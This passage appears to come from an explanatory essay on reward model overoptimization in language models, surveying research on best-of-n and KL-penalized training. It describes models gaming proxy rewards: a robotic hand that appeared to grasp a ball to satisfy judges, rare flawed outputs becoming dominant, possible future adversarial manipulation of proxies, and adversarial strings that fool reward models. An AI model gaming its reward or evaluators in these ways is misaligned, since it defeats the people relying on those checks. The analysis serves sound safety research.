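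This is plausible, but they did not check it by looking at which answers had lost gold reward and why. It also does not show which kind of extremal Goodhart occurred. The best-of-n formula gives a curve with the same shape as in the earlier example of summaries with too much detail, but a few complete failures could produce the same average.

### What the experiment left out

Gao and colleagues did not expect to see adversarial Goodhart, in which the model being optimized actively manipulates the proxy, because they thought their GPT-3-series models were not powerful enough. They wrote that more capable systems might one day do this and that their scaling laws might then break down, so they advised caution about extrapolating. They also thought adversarial behavior might come with "phase changes", abrupt shifts that break the smooth trends.

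The experiment also leaves out the gap between labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues illustrate this gap with a simulated robotic hand that other researchers had trained on human feedback. The hand learned to appear to grasp a ball, because that was enough to satisfy the people judging it. A similar mistake in the gold model would count as quality in this experiment.

The researchers also worried that the gold model and the proxies might be too alike, since all of them used the GPT-3 architecture. If they shared a flaw, answers that exploited it would score well on both, and the gold curve would not fall. Human ratings might therefore decline before gold scores did. Nearly all the results came from one set of instructions, although the researchers saw visually similar curves in a second environment, where the task was to answer questions using a web browser.

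### The same curve without a reward model

Many developers now use *direct alignment* methods, which skip the reward model. These methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, with both probabilities measured against the starting model's. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested three such methods (DPO, IPO and SLiC). They trained models of 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, with seven settings for how tightly to hold each model to its starting point.

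There was no gold reward model either. The measure of quality was the share of each model's summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the ones in the dataset. This share rose and then fell as KL increased. In runs with loose constraints, it often peaked after a quarter of a pass through the data. The smallest model's share began to fall almost immediately, while the largest model's fell little or not at all under IPO.

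Overoptimization is harder to define here, because there is no separate proxy score that could keep rising. But the win rate still rose and then fell, and the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fit this curve well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, which is the shape of the best-of-n formula, fit about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The results are therefore stronger evidence for a rise and fall than for either formula. Each measurement used 256 prompts, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and small differences in shape would be hard to detect.

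Rafailov and colleagues suggest a cause that does not involve a faulty reward model. For example, a prompt might have three possible answers, A, B and C, that are equally likely at the start. The dataset contains one comparison in which A beats B and one in which B beats A. From this data, the model can learn only that A and B should stay equally likely. It fits the data perfectly if it gives them 50% each, but also if it gives them 1% each and puts the other 98% on C, which nobody has judged.

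### Which shapes are possible?

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that, for best-of-n and similar methods, the average true reward changes direction at most once as optimization gets stronger. It can therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

As stated, the theorem is too general. It requires only that the true reward is bounded and never negative. Suppose that, when all of the starting model's answers are ranked by proxy reward, their true quality is as follows:

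| Place in the proxy ranking | True quality |
|---|---|
| Bottom 90% | 0 |
| From 90% to 99.9% | 1 |
| From 99.9% to 99.999% | 0 |
| Top 0.001% | 1 |

As shown earlier, the best of n draws lands below place u with probability u^n. The average therefore rises from 0.10 at n = 1 to 0.95 at n = 50, falls to 0.10 at n = 10,000, and rises again to nearly 1 at n = 1,000,000. The proof is wrong because it applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with n. For best-of-n, its conclusion does hold if true quality changes direction at most once from the bottom of the proxy ranking to the top.

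That condition may often be reasonable, but it is hard to check because it concerns the extreme top of the ranking, where there are few samples. Even where it holds, an average that has risen up to n = 1,000 can still start to fall at some larger n.

Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and deliberately made the proxy wrong about the ones it ranked highest. They compared ordinary best-of-n with *soft best-of-n*, which usually picks a high-scoring answer but not always the highest. Even when the proxy was wrong about only the top 5%, soft best-of-n beat ordinary best-of-n by about 10% from n ≈ 50 onward. In a more realistic test, they trained small proxies on labels from a gold model, and in some runs the true score rose and then fell as n increased. Their method for choosing the best n needs true scores for a sample of answers, so it can't detect a drop that the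 sample doesn't reach.

### How much does more data help?

Gao and colleagues had not found a clean formula for the effect of training data. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL that the optimized model may spend, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly in proportion to

√(the smaller of log M and K)

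The best of m draws from a normal distribution is about √(2·log m) standard deviations above the mean. With a budget of K nats, optimization can select roughly the best of e^K answers, a gain of about √(2K). M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and in this model they carry no information about any others. Even perfect use of the data can't do better than picking the best of those, which limits the gain to about √(2·log 2M). The lower limit applies, so there is little point in letting K grow faster than log M.

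Aouad and colleagues tested the formula's prediction about data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). For each proxy, they found the n, up to 8,192, that gave the highest average gold score, and examined how that peak depended on M. Data had strongly diminishing returns, as predicted. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%.

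For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, and a line in log M explained 99.0%. With noisy labels, log M fit that proxy slightly better. For the larger proxies with noiseless labels, the square root had a clearer advantage. The evidence for slow, logarithmic growth is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the square root.

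The new law also describes a different part of the curve, since its formula levels off when K exceeds log M, whereas the 2022 formulas turn downward. The theory assumes that the proxy makes the best possible use of its data, in which case optimizing harder against it does not reduce expected quality. It also assumes that gold scores are normally distributed. When Aouad and colleagues checked this on four prompts, all four distributions had a longer tail on the low side. The law still fit the peak averages, but the departures from normality were clearest at the extremes, which the classic claim is about.

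### What the researchers plotted

The main plots in these four papers show the following quantities:

| Study | Measure of quality | Plotted against |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Average score from a gold reward model | Square root of KL |
| Rafailov and colleagues | Share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the dataset's | Square root of KL |
| Khalaf and colleagues | Average true reward | n or KL |
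| Aouad and colleagues | Highest average gain in gold reward over all n tried | Number of comparisons |

None of the four teams sorted outputs by failure type. Rafailov and colleagues came closest by measuring how well an answer's length predicted the change in its probability. Length predicted this change better in smaller models and in models that had stayed close to their starting point. Quality still declined under a training method that corrected for length, so padding was probably not the only problem.

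They also trained a small network to choose paths through a decision tree, using a single comparison between two paths. Training moved a substantial share of the probability onto paths outside that comparison, mostly onto a few of them. As in the classic claim, outputs that nobody had judged became common. But the experiment defined no true quality for the paths, so we can't say whether they were failures.

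Gao and colleagues printed some of the answers that best-of-n selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge". From n = 100 to n = 1,000 it was a description of a tornado, with a much lower gold score, and at n = 30,000 it was a description of a pothole. The later answers are wrong in ordinary ways, and one riddle can't show a trend. However, the gold model, which stands in for true quality, gave the pothole 0.55 and the sponge 0.48, even though the pothole is the worse answer.

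## What can a falling average hide, and what can it rule out?

An average gold score depends on which kinds of output a model produces and on how good each kind is. Suppose that somebody sorts the outputs into types, such as honest summaries and boasts about expert praise. If type k makes up a share p_k of the outputs and has a mean gold score of g_k, then

average gold score = p₁g₁ + p₂g₂ + p₃g₃ + …

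A change in the average splits exactly into two parts, each summed over the types:

part from shares = (change in share) × (mean score, averaged over before and after)

part from quality = (change in mean score) × (share, averaged over before and after)

Here is an invented example on the 1-to-7 scale:

| | Share before | Share after | Mean score before | Mean score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest summaries | 98% | 90% | 6.0 | 5.8 |
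| Boasts | 2% | 10% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The average falls by 0.58, from 5.90 to 5.32. The change in shares contributes −0.08 × 5.9 + 0.08 × 1.0, or about −0.39. The change in quality contributes −0.2 × 0.94, or about −0.19. About two-thirds of the fall therefore comes from boasts becoming more common, and the rest comes from honest summaries getting slightly worse.

The outputs can also change completely while the average ends up where it began. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a model with only five possible outputs, so the effect of best-of-n can be calculated exactly. The proxy ranks the outputs from A (lowest) to E (highest). It correctly ranks C above A and B, but wrongly puts the rare outputs D and E at the top.

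| Output | True quality | Starting share | Share at n = 8 | Share at n = 87 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 50% | 0.4% | 0% |
| B | 0.5 | 30% | 16.4% | 0% |
| C | 0.9 | 16% | 55.4% | 2.9% |
| D | 0.4 | 3.5% | 23.9% | 61.8% |
| E | 0.1 | 0.5% | 3.9% | 35.3% |
| Average quality | | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.31 |

At n = 87 the average is back at its starting value, but outputs A and B, which made up 80% of the original outputs, have almost disappeared. Output E's share has risen from one in 200 to more than one in three.

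The split depends on how finely researchers divide outputs into types. In Wahi's example each output is its own type, and the quality of a fixed output can't change, so the whole effect comes from changes in the types' shares. If D and E counted as a single type, some of the effect would appear as a decline in quality within that type. Researchers therefore need to say how they defined the types, and to label outputs by type as well as score them.

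### Three ways to lose 0.3

Suppose all of a model's answers start with the same gold score. The average falls by 0.3 if every answer loses 0.3, if one in ten loses 3, or if one in a thousand loses 300, which could be a disaster for a few people.

An ordinary reward model probably couldn't register the third case at all. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) uses two reward models, one with scores from about −7 to 7 and the other with scores usually between about −10 and 10. On the wider scale, an answer can usually lose at most about 20 points. If one answer in a thousand loses that much, the average falls by only 0.02 points.

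The limited range is a natural result of training on comparisons. The usual formula predicts that labelers will choose the better answer 99.9% of the time when the gap is 7 points, and the worse one about twice in a billion comparisons when the gap is 20. No realistic dataset could show whether the right gap was 20 or 300, so training does almost nothing to push the scores further apart.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, use a simple example to show that comparisons leave out how serious a mistake is. Nearly every time, an answer with an obvious spelling mistake will lose to the corrected version, and an answer with dangerous medical advice will lose to an accurate one. The two sets of comparisons look the same, although the second mistake is far worse. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the proxies had even less information about severity than the gold model,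 because the training labels recorded which answer had the higher gold score but not how much higher it was.

A failure can also be too rare to affect the average, even if the gold model scores it sensibly. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) looked for 14 families of degenerate answers to math problems, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". Before any training against a judge, these made up 19 of 174,760 responses, or about one in 9,200. If one output in 10,000 fails and scores 5 points lower than it otherwise would, the average falls by 0.0005. When scores have a standard deviation of 1, an average over 10,000 outputs has a standard error of 0.01, twenty times larger than that drop. But as Zhao and colleagues point out, a widely used model may answer billions of queries, so even a one-in-a-million failure would happen thousands of times.

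The average proxy reward can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose one output in a thousand changes to a text whose proxy reward is a million points too high, while the other 999 stay the same. The average proxy reward rises by about 1,000, but the average gold score hardly moves. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that something like this can happen when a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are not vanishingly rare. Some optimized models can then reach any proxy reward with no more true quality than the starting model. The reward models they measured seemed to have light-tailed errors, so the result is mainly a warning about other kinds of score.

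### Doesn't expected value already count disasters?

One could object that an average is an expected value, which already gives rare disasters their proper weight. If one answer in a thousand is 300 points worse, the average falls by 0.3 points, and someone who accepts expected value should consider this just as bad as every answer losing 0.3 points.

The objection is correct if the score measures severity on the right scale. If the true loss is 300 but the score can record a loss of at most 20, the disaster gets a fifteenth of its proper weight in the average. If the true loss is 300,000, the average should fall by 300 but still falls by only 0.02.

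Whitfill and Slocum also want developers to maximize an average, and propose better data for doing so. In their example, one model corrects a critical medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100, while another makes two stylistic improvements worth 0.2 each. The second model wins two comparisons out of three, but the first is much better overall. They prove that no training method using only comparisons can always pick the best available model, because the same comparisons fit different judgments about which improvements matter most.

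Their remedy is to ask labelers how much they would pay to replace one answer with another. With enough judgments to cover every prompt and answer, maximizing the average does select the best model. They collected more than 25,000 judgments, and a model trained on them predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on comparisons. Labelers reported that each judgment took only 6–10% longer.

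This helps with everyday mistakes, but it's less clear that it helps with disasters. The labelers stated what they would pay out of a fixed budget, which limits how large any one value can be. The conversations were also ordinary. In one high-value judgment, which the researchers picked at random, the worse answer was only the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". A reward model would not learn from many judgments like that how to score an answer that could get someone killed.

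### When the gold model is wrong too

So far the gold model has correctly identified which outputs are bad, though not how bad they are, but it may also share the proxy's errors. Suppose the proxy score is the sum of true quality, an error that the gold model also makes, and an error that only the proxy makes. If all three are independent, normally distributed and have equal variance, an output that scores 3 points above average on the proxy will on average be only 1 point above average in true quality. The two errors account for the other 2 points. The gold score includes the shared error, so on average it will be 2 points above its own average. A researcher who compares the two scores will find 1 point of error when there are 2.

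A small test from *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents take shortcuts planted in machine-learning tasks, suggests how strongly such errors can overlap. Two judge models from different companies decided whether each agent had cheated, and they agreed on 93.6% of runs. On 25 mostly difficult cases, each judge matched the human label 19 times. Both were wrong on five cases, whereas independent errors at that rate would overlap on only one or two. The sample is tiny and not random, but it shows why agreement between two models is weak evidence that both are right.

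The gold model may also score a failure highly if its training data had no examples of it. In a case Wahi reports, an automated optimizer rewrote a model's instructions so that its explanations used a judge's preferred vocabulary. The share of explanations that the judge passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, which would have looked like a large improvement in the judge's average verdict, but the model's precision at finding defects did not change.

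A judge model that agrees well with people on ordinary answers may agree with them much less on other material. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 27 of the 54 judge models agreed with human annotators at a level the researchers considered human-like. But a judge described in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) matched human labels 80% of the time on the small set of cases its developers had used to tune it, and 51.9% of the time on the full set. Optimization makes the problem worse. Wahi notes that a type of mistake can be too rare to affect a judge's measured accuracy and still account for most of what an optimized model produces.

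The most direct check is to have people rate the optimized outputs. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) did this for language models optimized against reward models trained on human comparisons. The ratings rose and then fell, as they had in the earlier summarization work.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with GPT-4 instead of people labeling the training data and judging the results. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of human annotators 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%), but its ratings didn't fall. It also rated best-of-1,024 higher than reinforcement learning, while people preferred reinforcement learning. The researchers suspected that inconsistent human labels had produced a worse proxy, since GPT-4's labels varied much less. Inconsistency can't be the whole explanation, because Gao and colleagues used perfectly consistent labels and still saw a fall. Whatever the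 cause, two judges with nearly the same agreement rate led to opposite conclusions about whether more optimization would do harm.

People sometimes confirm the gains. In *Z-Reward* (2026), professional annotators compared images from an optimized generator and its starting model without knowing which was which. The share of prompts where they preferred the optimized image was 41.3 percentage points higher than the share where they preferred the original. This is good evidence that the optimization helped, but a comparison at one level of optimization pressure can't show whether quality had already peaked.

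In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), by Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, only another model checked the optimized outputs. The researchers trained models to write stories, using small judge models as proxies and a larger one from the same family as gold. The gold judge agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of pairs of human-written stories. It rated writers trained with judges that answered immediately higher than writers trained with judges that reasoned first. In two of these matchups, the rating gaps would correspond to the higher-rated writer winning roughly 70% and 80% of comparisons on the usual Elo scale, which converts win rates into ratings. A second judge compared stories from the same two matchups and chose the gold judge's favorite 17 times out of 40 and 25 times out of 40. Forty comparisons per matchup are too few to tell which writers were better, but the second judge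 apparently found much less difference between them.

The same work contains a failure that scoring one story at a time would miss. When one writer's score from the gold judge peaked, 94% of that writer's stories began with the same line. Each story might be perfectly good by itself. The repetition shows only when the stories are compared, so an average of separate scores can't detect it even if every score is correct.

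### What a high average rules out

An average can still rule out a lot when the gold model recognizes the failure in question. Suppose no output can score above U, and every output of some failure type scores at most L. If the failure's share is q, the average is highest when each failure scores L and everything else scores U:

average ≤ q·L + (1 − q)·U

Rearranging gives a cap on how common the failure can be:

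q ≤ (U − average) / (U − L)

Suppose the gold model scores a boast at most 2 on the 1-to-7 scale. If the average is 5.5, boasts make up at most (7 − 5.5)/(7 − 2), or 30%, of the outputs, so they can't be the dominant failure. Any average above 4.5 rules out a dominant failure that scores 2 or less. This is evidence against one form of the classic claim, and nobody has to read or sort the outputs to get it.

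The cap depends on the level of the average, not on whether the average is rising or falling. If the average drops from 6.0 to 5.5, the cap rises from 20% to 30%. The drop allows for more boasts but doesn't show that there are any.

A low average rules out much less. The medical model trained against a rubric peaked at a gold score of 31.2%, so as many as 69% of its answers could have been worth zero. There is no particular reason to think that many were, since decent answers can score low on a strict rubric. The cap is also of little use for rare failures. The average would have to be above 6.995 to show that boasts make up less than one output in a thousand.

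Many reward models have no fixed maximum score. In that case, the standard deviation of the optimized model's scores can replace the ceiling. If the standard deviation is s, and every failure scores at least t points below the average, a standard result called Cantelli's inequality gives

q ≤ s² / (s² + t²)

With s = 1 and t = 3, the failure makes up at most 10% of outputs. Researchers could therefore make their gold-reward curves more informative by reporting the standard deviation at each point.

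All of these caps fail if the gold model gives the failure a high score. When it gives boasts 6.9 points, L is almost as high as U, and an average of 5.5 doesn't limit boasts at all.

Wahi derives a different kind of limit from KL divergence. If the proxy's errors all lie within a range of width M, optimization can change the gap between average proxy reward and average true quality by at most

M × √(KL/2)

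If both scores run from 0 to 1, errors can run from −1 to 1, so M is 2. At a KL of 0.02 nats, the gap can change by at most 0.2. At best-of-10, where the KL is 1.4 nats, the limit is about 1.7 out of a possible 2, which is too loose to be useful. The formula can therefore rule out a large change in the gap under very light optimization, but not at the levels where researchers have seen quality fall.

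### Looking at the worst outputs

Researchers can report more than the average without sorting outputs into types. One option is a percentile, such as the score that 1% of outputs fall below. Another is *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR. As *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, this is the average over a chosen worst fraction of responses. For the three cases that share a fall of 0.3, the measures give these results:

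| | Every answer loses 0.3 | One in ten loses 3 | One in a thousand loses 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the average | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Fall in the median | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Fall in the 1st percentile | 0.3 | 3 | 0 |
| Fall in the average of the worst 1% | 0.3 | 3 | 30 |

The 1st percentile misses the third case completely, because the disasters are too rare to affect it. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) makes the same criticism of percentiles and recommends CVaR, which includes the most extreme scores.

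Zhao and colleagues showed that this can matter in practice. They had a small language model continue the phrase "This man is a" with at most two tokens (words or pieces of words). With such short outputs, they could calculate the exact probability that a continuation contained a word from a list of mostly swear words. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly at first and then very slowly, because it directly discourages a bad output only when the model produces it. A method that searches for low-scoring outputs and trains the model to avoid them made bad continuations far less likely than ordinary reinforcement learning did, although the average reward was nearly identical.

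In larger experiments, they plotted the share of outputs below a fixed score alongside an average that included the KL penalty. They chose the cutoffs, −5 for one reward model and −7 for the other, by reading outputs and finding a score below which most were clearly terrible. They reached similar conclusions using CVaR instead.

However, the scores in these larger experiments came from the same reward model that the researchers were optimizing against. If that model gave a bad output a high score, the output would have counted as one of the best, so neither the cutoff nor CVaR would have caught it. A separate gold model helps only if it does not also score that output highly. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* instead treats human scores as the truth and adjusts the machine's scores to match, but people would have to score some examples of a new failure before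 the adjustment could account for it.

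## When does selection turn a rare failure into the usual result?

How quickly a failure type spreads under optimization depends mostly on its base rate and on how its proxy reward compares with that of good answers. In simple cases, a few lines of algebra give the failure's share of outputs at any optimization pressure and how much warning people would get.

### Picking the best of n

Suppose a summarizer boasts about expert praise in one output out of 10,000, and the reward model scores every boast above every honest summary. Best-of-n returns a boast whenever at least one of the n draws is a boast. If p is the base rate, all n draws are honest with probability (1 − p)^n, so

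share of boasts = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The reward model might also score a few excellent summaries above the boasts. Let r be the share of the starting model's outputs that do this, and suppose all boasts get the same score. Best-of-n now returns a boast only if it draws at least one boast and none of the excellent summaries:

share of boasts = (1 − r)^n − (1 − r − p)^n

With p = 1 in 10,000, and using the standard formula for KL, the results are:

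| n | KL in nats | Share of boasts if nothing beats them | If 1 output in 100,000 beats them | If 1 output in 10,000 beats them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 9.5% | 9.4% | 8.6% |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 63% | 57% | 23% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 99.8% | 55% | 0.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 100% | under 0.01% | 0% |

While boasts are rare among the selected outputs, ten times as many draws make them about ten times as common. If nothing beats a boast, the share of selected outputs that are boasts rises from 5% to 95% as the number of draws, n, grows from about 500 to 30,000. Any failure with a small base rate needs the same sixtyfold increase in draws to go from 5% to 95%. For a one-in-a-million failure, that means going from about 51,000 draws to 3 million.

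The three scenarios are hard to tell apart up to n = 1,000. After that, if one output in 100,000 beats a boast, boasts peak at 72% of the selected answers near n = 24,000, then decline as excellent summaries become likely to appear. If one output in 10,000 beats a boast, boasts never exceed 25%. Someone who stopped testing at n = 1,000 would see boasts become far more common but wouldn't know whether they would ever become the majority.

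The classic argument's premise that some bad output outscores every good one is therefore stronger than necessary. In this model, a failure becomes the usual result over some range of n if it is about 3.4 times as common as the good answers that outscore it.

### When scores vary

Real scores vary within each group. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose both groups have normally distributed scores, with a higher mean for right answers and a wider spread for wrong ones. At small n the higher mean matters most, and accuracy improves. But the best of n draws is about √(2·log n) standard deviations above its group's mean, so at large n the group with the wider spread wins. The two groups draw level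 at roughly

n = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

With means 1 point apart and standard deviations of 1 and 1.25, this is about 3,000. If the wider standard deviation is 1.2 instead, it is about 270,000, so a small error in measuring the spread greatly changes the prediction.

The estimate also ignores how common wrong answers are. Yano and colleagues give a fuller equation that includes this base rate, but it made very little difference to accuracy in their experiments. The base rate would matter a great deal for a rare failure. If the wrong answers in the first example had a base rate of one in 10,000, the fuller equation would put the crossover above 10^18 draws. Best-of-n therefore can't practically make a rare failure the usual result if its scores are only a bit noisier than those of good answers.

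The researchers tested their account on 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a language model and a math or programming problem. The reward models they tried gave right answers higher scores on average, but the scores of wrong answers often had a larger variance, and in some settings accuracy rose and then fell as n grew. "Wrong" is a broad category, so these results do not show that the wrong answers at large n were of a new kind.

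The usual way to test a reward model is to count how often it scores the better of two answers higher. This pairwise accuracy determines whether going from one draw to two helps, but it is a weak test of performance with many draws. That performance depends on the answers with the very highest scores, which have almost no effect on pairwise accuracy.

### Training with a KL penalty

For reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, let w be the penalty's weight, p the failure's base rate and q its share after training. Suppose the failure scores A points more than every other output, and all the others score the same. Ideal training chooses q to maximize the gain in reward minus the penalty:

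A·q − w·[ q·log(q/p) + (1 − q)·log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ]

The expression in square brackets is the KL divergence. At the maximum, the slope with respect to q is zero:

A = w·[ log(q/(1 − q)) − log(p/(1 − p)) ]

Rearranging gives

q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) × e^(A/w)

Training therefore multiplies the failure's odds by e^(A/w). With more than two kinds of output, each output's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(score/w). *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this rule in much the same way, and *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that no other distribution does as well. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that physicists know the rule as the Boltzmann distribution, with temperature in place of the penalty weight.

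For a failure with a base rate of one in a million and an advantage of 1 point, the formula gives:

| 1/w | Log-odds of failure | Share of outputs | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −13.8 | 0.0001% | 0 |
| 4.6 | −9.2 | 0.01% | 0.0004 |
| 9.2 | −4.6 | 1% | 0.08 |
| 13.8 | 0 | 50% | 6.2 |
| 18.4 | 4.6 | 99% | 13.6 |

This failure's share of outputs goes from 1% to 99% as 1/w doubles from 9.2 to 18.4. The KL column gives a reason not to use KL to judge how close a failure is. When this failure reaches 1% of outputs under the ideal optimizer, KL is only 0.08 nats, because the other 99% of outputs hardly change. Best-of-n takes about 10,000 draws to reach the same 1%, which is 8.2 nats by the standard formula, because it also shifts probability among all the good answers.

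Good answers can compete here too. If their scores are normally distributed with standard deviation s, and A is the failure's advantage over their mean, the failure's log-odds become approximately

log p + A/w − s²/(2w²)

The last term comes from the best honest answers, which training also makes more common. As the penalty weakens, this term eventually outweighs the failure's advantage, so the failure's share peaks and then falls. The peak exceeds 50% only if A is more than s·√(2·log(1/p)). A one-in-a-million failure must therefore score at least 5.3 standard deviations above the average honest answer.

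If the penalty is removed, the base rate no longer matters. As *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) points out, the optimum is then the highest-scoring output that the starting model could produce at all.

These formulas describe a perfect optimizer. Aouad and colleagues used the general rule as an idealized form of reinforcement learning by reweighting 8,192 sampled answers per prompt. They found that the peak gold reward depended on the amount of training data in the same way as under best-of-n. This reweighting could not reveal a failure too rare to appear in the sample, however weak the penalty.

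### Smooth log-odds, sudden percentages

In the table above, the log-odds of the failure rise by 4.6 at every step, so the change looks gradual if someone plots that column. It looks sudden if they plot the percentages, because the failure stays at or below 1% of outputs for the first half of the range and then grows to nearly all outputs over the second half.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) made a similar point about emergent abilities, which are skills that seem absent from smaller language models and appear abruptly in larger ones. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability c, it gets the whole answer right with probability roughly c^5. As c rises evenly from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the share of correct answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%.

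When models from the GPT-3 family were tested on arithmetic problems, accuracy on whole answers seemed to jump with model size, but a score that counted individual errors in the same answers improved smoothly. A larger test set also showed that the smaller models were already doing better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit.

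A failure's share can likewise seem to be zero just because nobody has looked at enough outputs. But the comparison is limited because people who rely on the summaries care about the percentage, so a rise from 1% to 99% is a real and drastic change for them, even if the log-odds follow a straight line. The straight line makes the change predictable. Someone who measured shares of 0.01% at 1/w = 4.6 and 1% at 9.2 could extrapolate to 50% at 13.8.

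In a real training run, a failure's log-odds might not change steadily with 1/w the way the simple formula predicts. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, performance began to improve only after the model's general prediction error had fallen below a certain level, even with continuous metrics. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all of them. This research is about skills that models gain in training, so it is only indirect evidence about failures under optimization. Still, it is a reason to check a failure's log-odds for sudden jumps, which would suggest that training had done more than reweight existing behavior.

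### Many sudden switches can make a smooth average

Published gold-reward curves usually average over many prompts, which can hide sudden changes on individual prompts. Suppose that on each of ten prompts, the proxy scores a boast above every honest summary. The base rate of boasts is one in 100 on the first prompt, one in 1,000 on the second, and so on down to one in 100 billion on the tenth. Honest summaries have a gold score of 6 and boasts have a gold score of 1.

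At n = 100, boasts make up about 7% of the selected summaries across all ten prompts. Each tenfold increase in n after that adds 10 percentage points and lowers the average gold score by half a point, from 5.6 at n = 100 to 5.1 at n = 1,000 and 3.6 at n = 1 million. Plotted against KL, the decline is close to a straight line. On any single prompt, however, the selected summaries are nearly all honest until n gets close to one over the base rate, and soon afterward they are nearly all boasts. If the honest summaries also improved with selection, the average could rise before falling.

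The smooth curves that Gao and colleagues measured could therefore equally come from abrupt failures at different points on different prompts or from a gradual decline on every prompt. Only separate curves for each prompt could show which is happening.

The curves are evidence against a single severe flaw that takes over every prompt at the same point. If boasts had a base rate of one in 10,000 on all ten prompts, the average gold score would drop from 5.5 at n = 1,000 to 1.0 at n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues saw no such drop, so their set-up probably had no such flaw that the gold model could detect.

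Averaging over training runs can also hide a split in the results. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models trained to add numbers, whose results fell into two clusters depending on the random seed, so an average over those runs would describe few of them well. The clusters remained when error was measured on a continuous scale.

### How large are the errors?

The examples so far assume that a particular bad output has a high score. Other researchers start from the distribution of errors, treating the proxy score as the sum of true quality and an error. The effect of strong selection then depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

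An error is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed. A normally distributed error that is at least 4 standard deviations above average has less than a 1% chance of being at least 5 above. If the chance of exceeding x is instead 1/x³, the tail is heavy, and an error above 4 has a 51% chance of being above 5.

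When quality and error are both normally distributed, a very high score most likely comes from a fair amount of each. If only the error is heavy-tailed, the most likely source is an enormous error combined with ordinary quality. Kwa and colleagues proved that in the heavy-tailed case, under some further conditions, selecting for ever higher scores brings average quality back to that of the starting model. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. Average quality instead keeps rising if the error is light-tailed enough and quality has no upper limit. Both results assume that error and quality are independent.

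A KL penalty may not prevent catastrophic Goodhart, because making huge errors more common can add very little KL divergence. With the 1/x³ tail, one output in 10^12 has an error above 10,000. Making such outputs as common as one in 1,000 raises the average proxy score by at least 10 points but adds only about 0.02 nats of KL divergence. If errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average score by 10 points through error alone would require 50 nats.

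"Catastrophic" here means that optimization has achieved nothing, which is much milder than what the classic argument predicts. In the 0.02-nat example, 999 outputs in 1,000 are unchanged, so no failure is dominant. When error is independent of quality, selecting high scores also cannot lower average quality, because a better output needs less error to reach any given score and so is never less likely to be selected than a worse one.

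Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores from two public reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used each model to score 30,000 strings of random tokens, and the larger model to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The distributions looked roughly normal, except for the larger model's scores for random strings, which could have been either light-tailed or heavy-tailed.

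Because random sampling rarely reaches extreme scores, they also used a search method designed to find text that makes a model misbehave. The best string it found scored about 2 points above the chat model's average. But the chat model was so unlikely to write this string that a model using it 1% of the time would diverge from the chat model by 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

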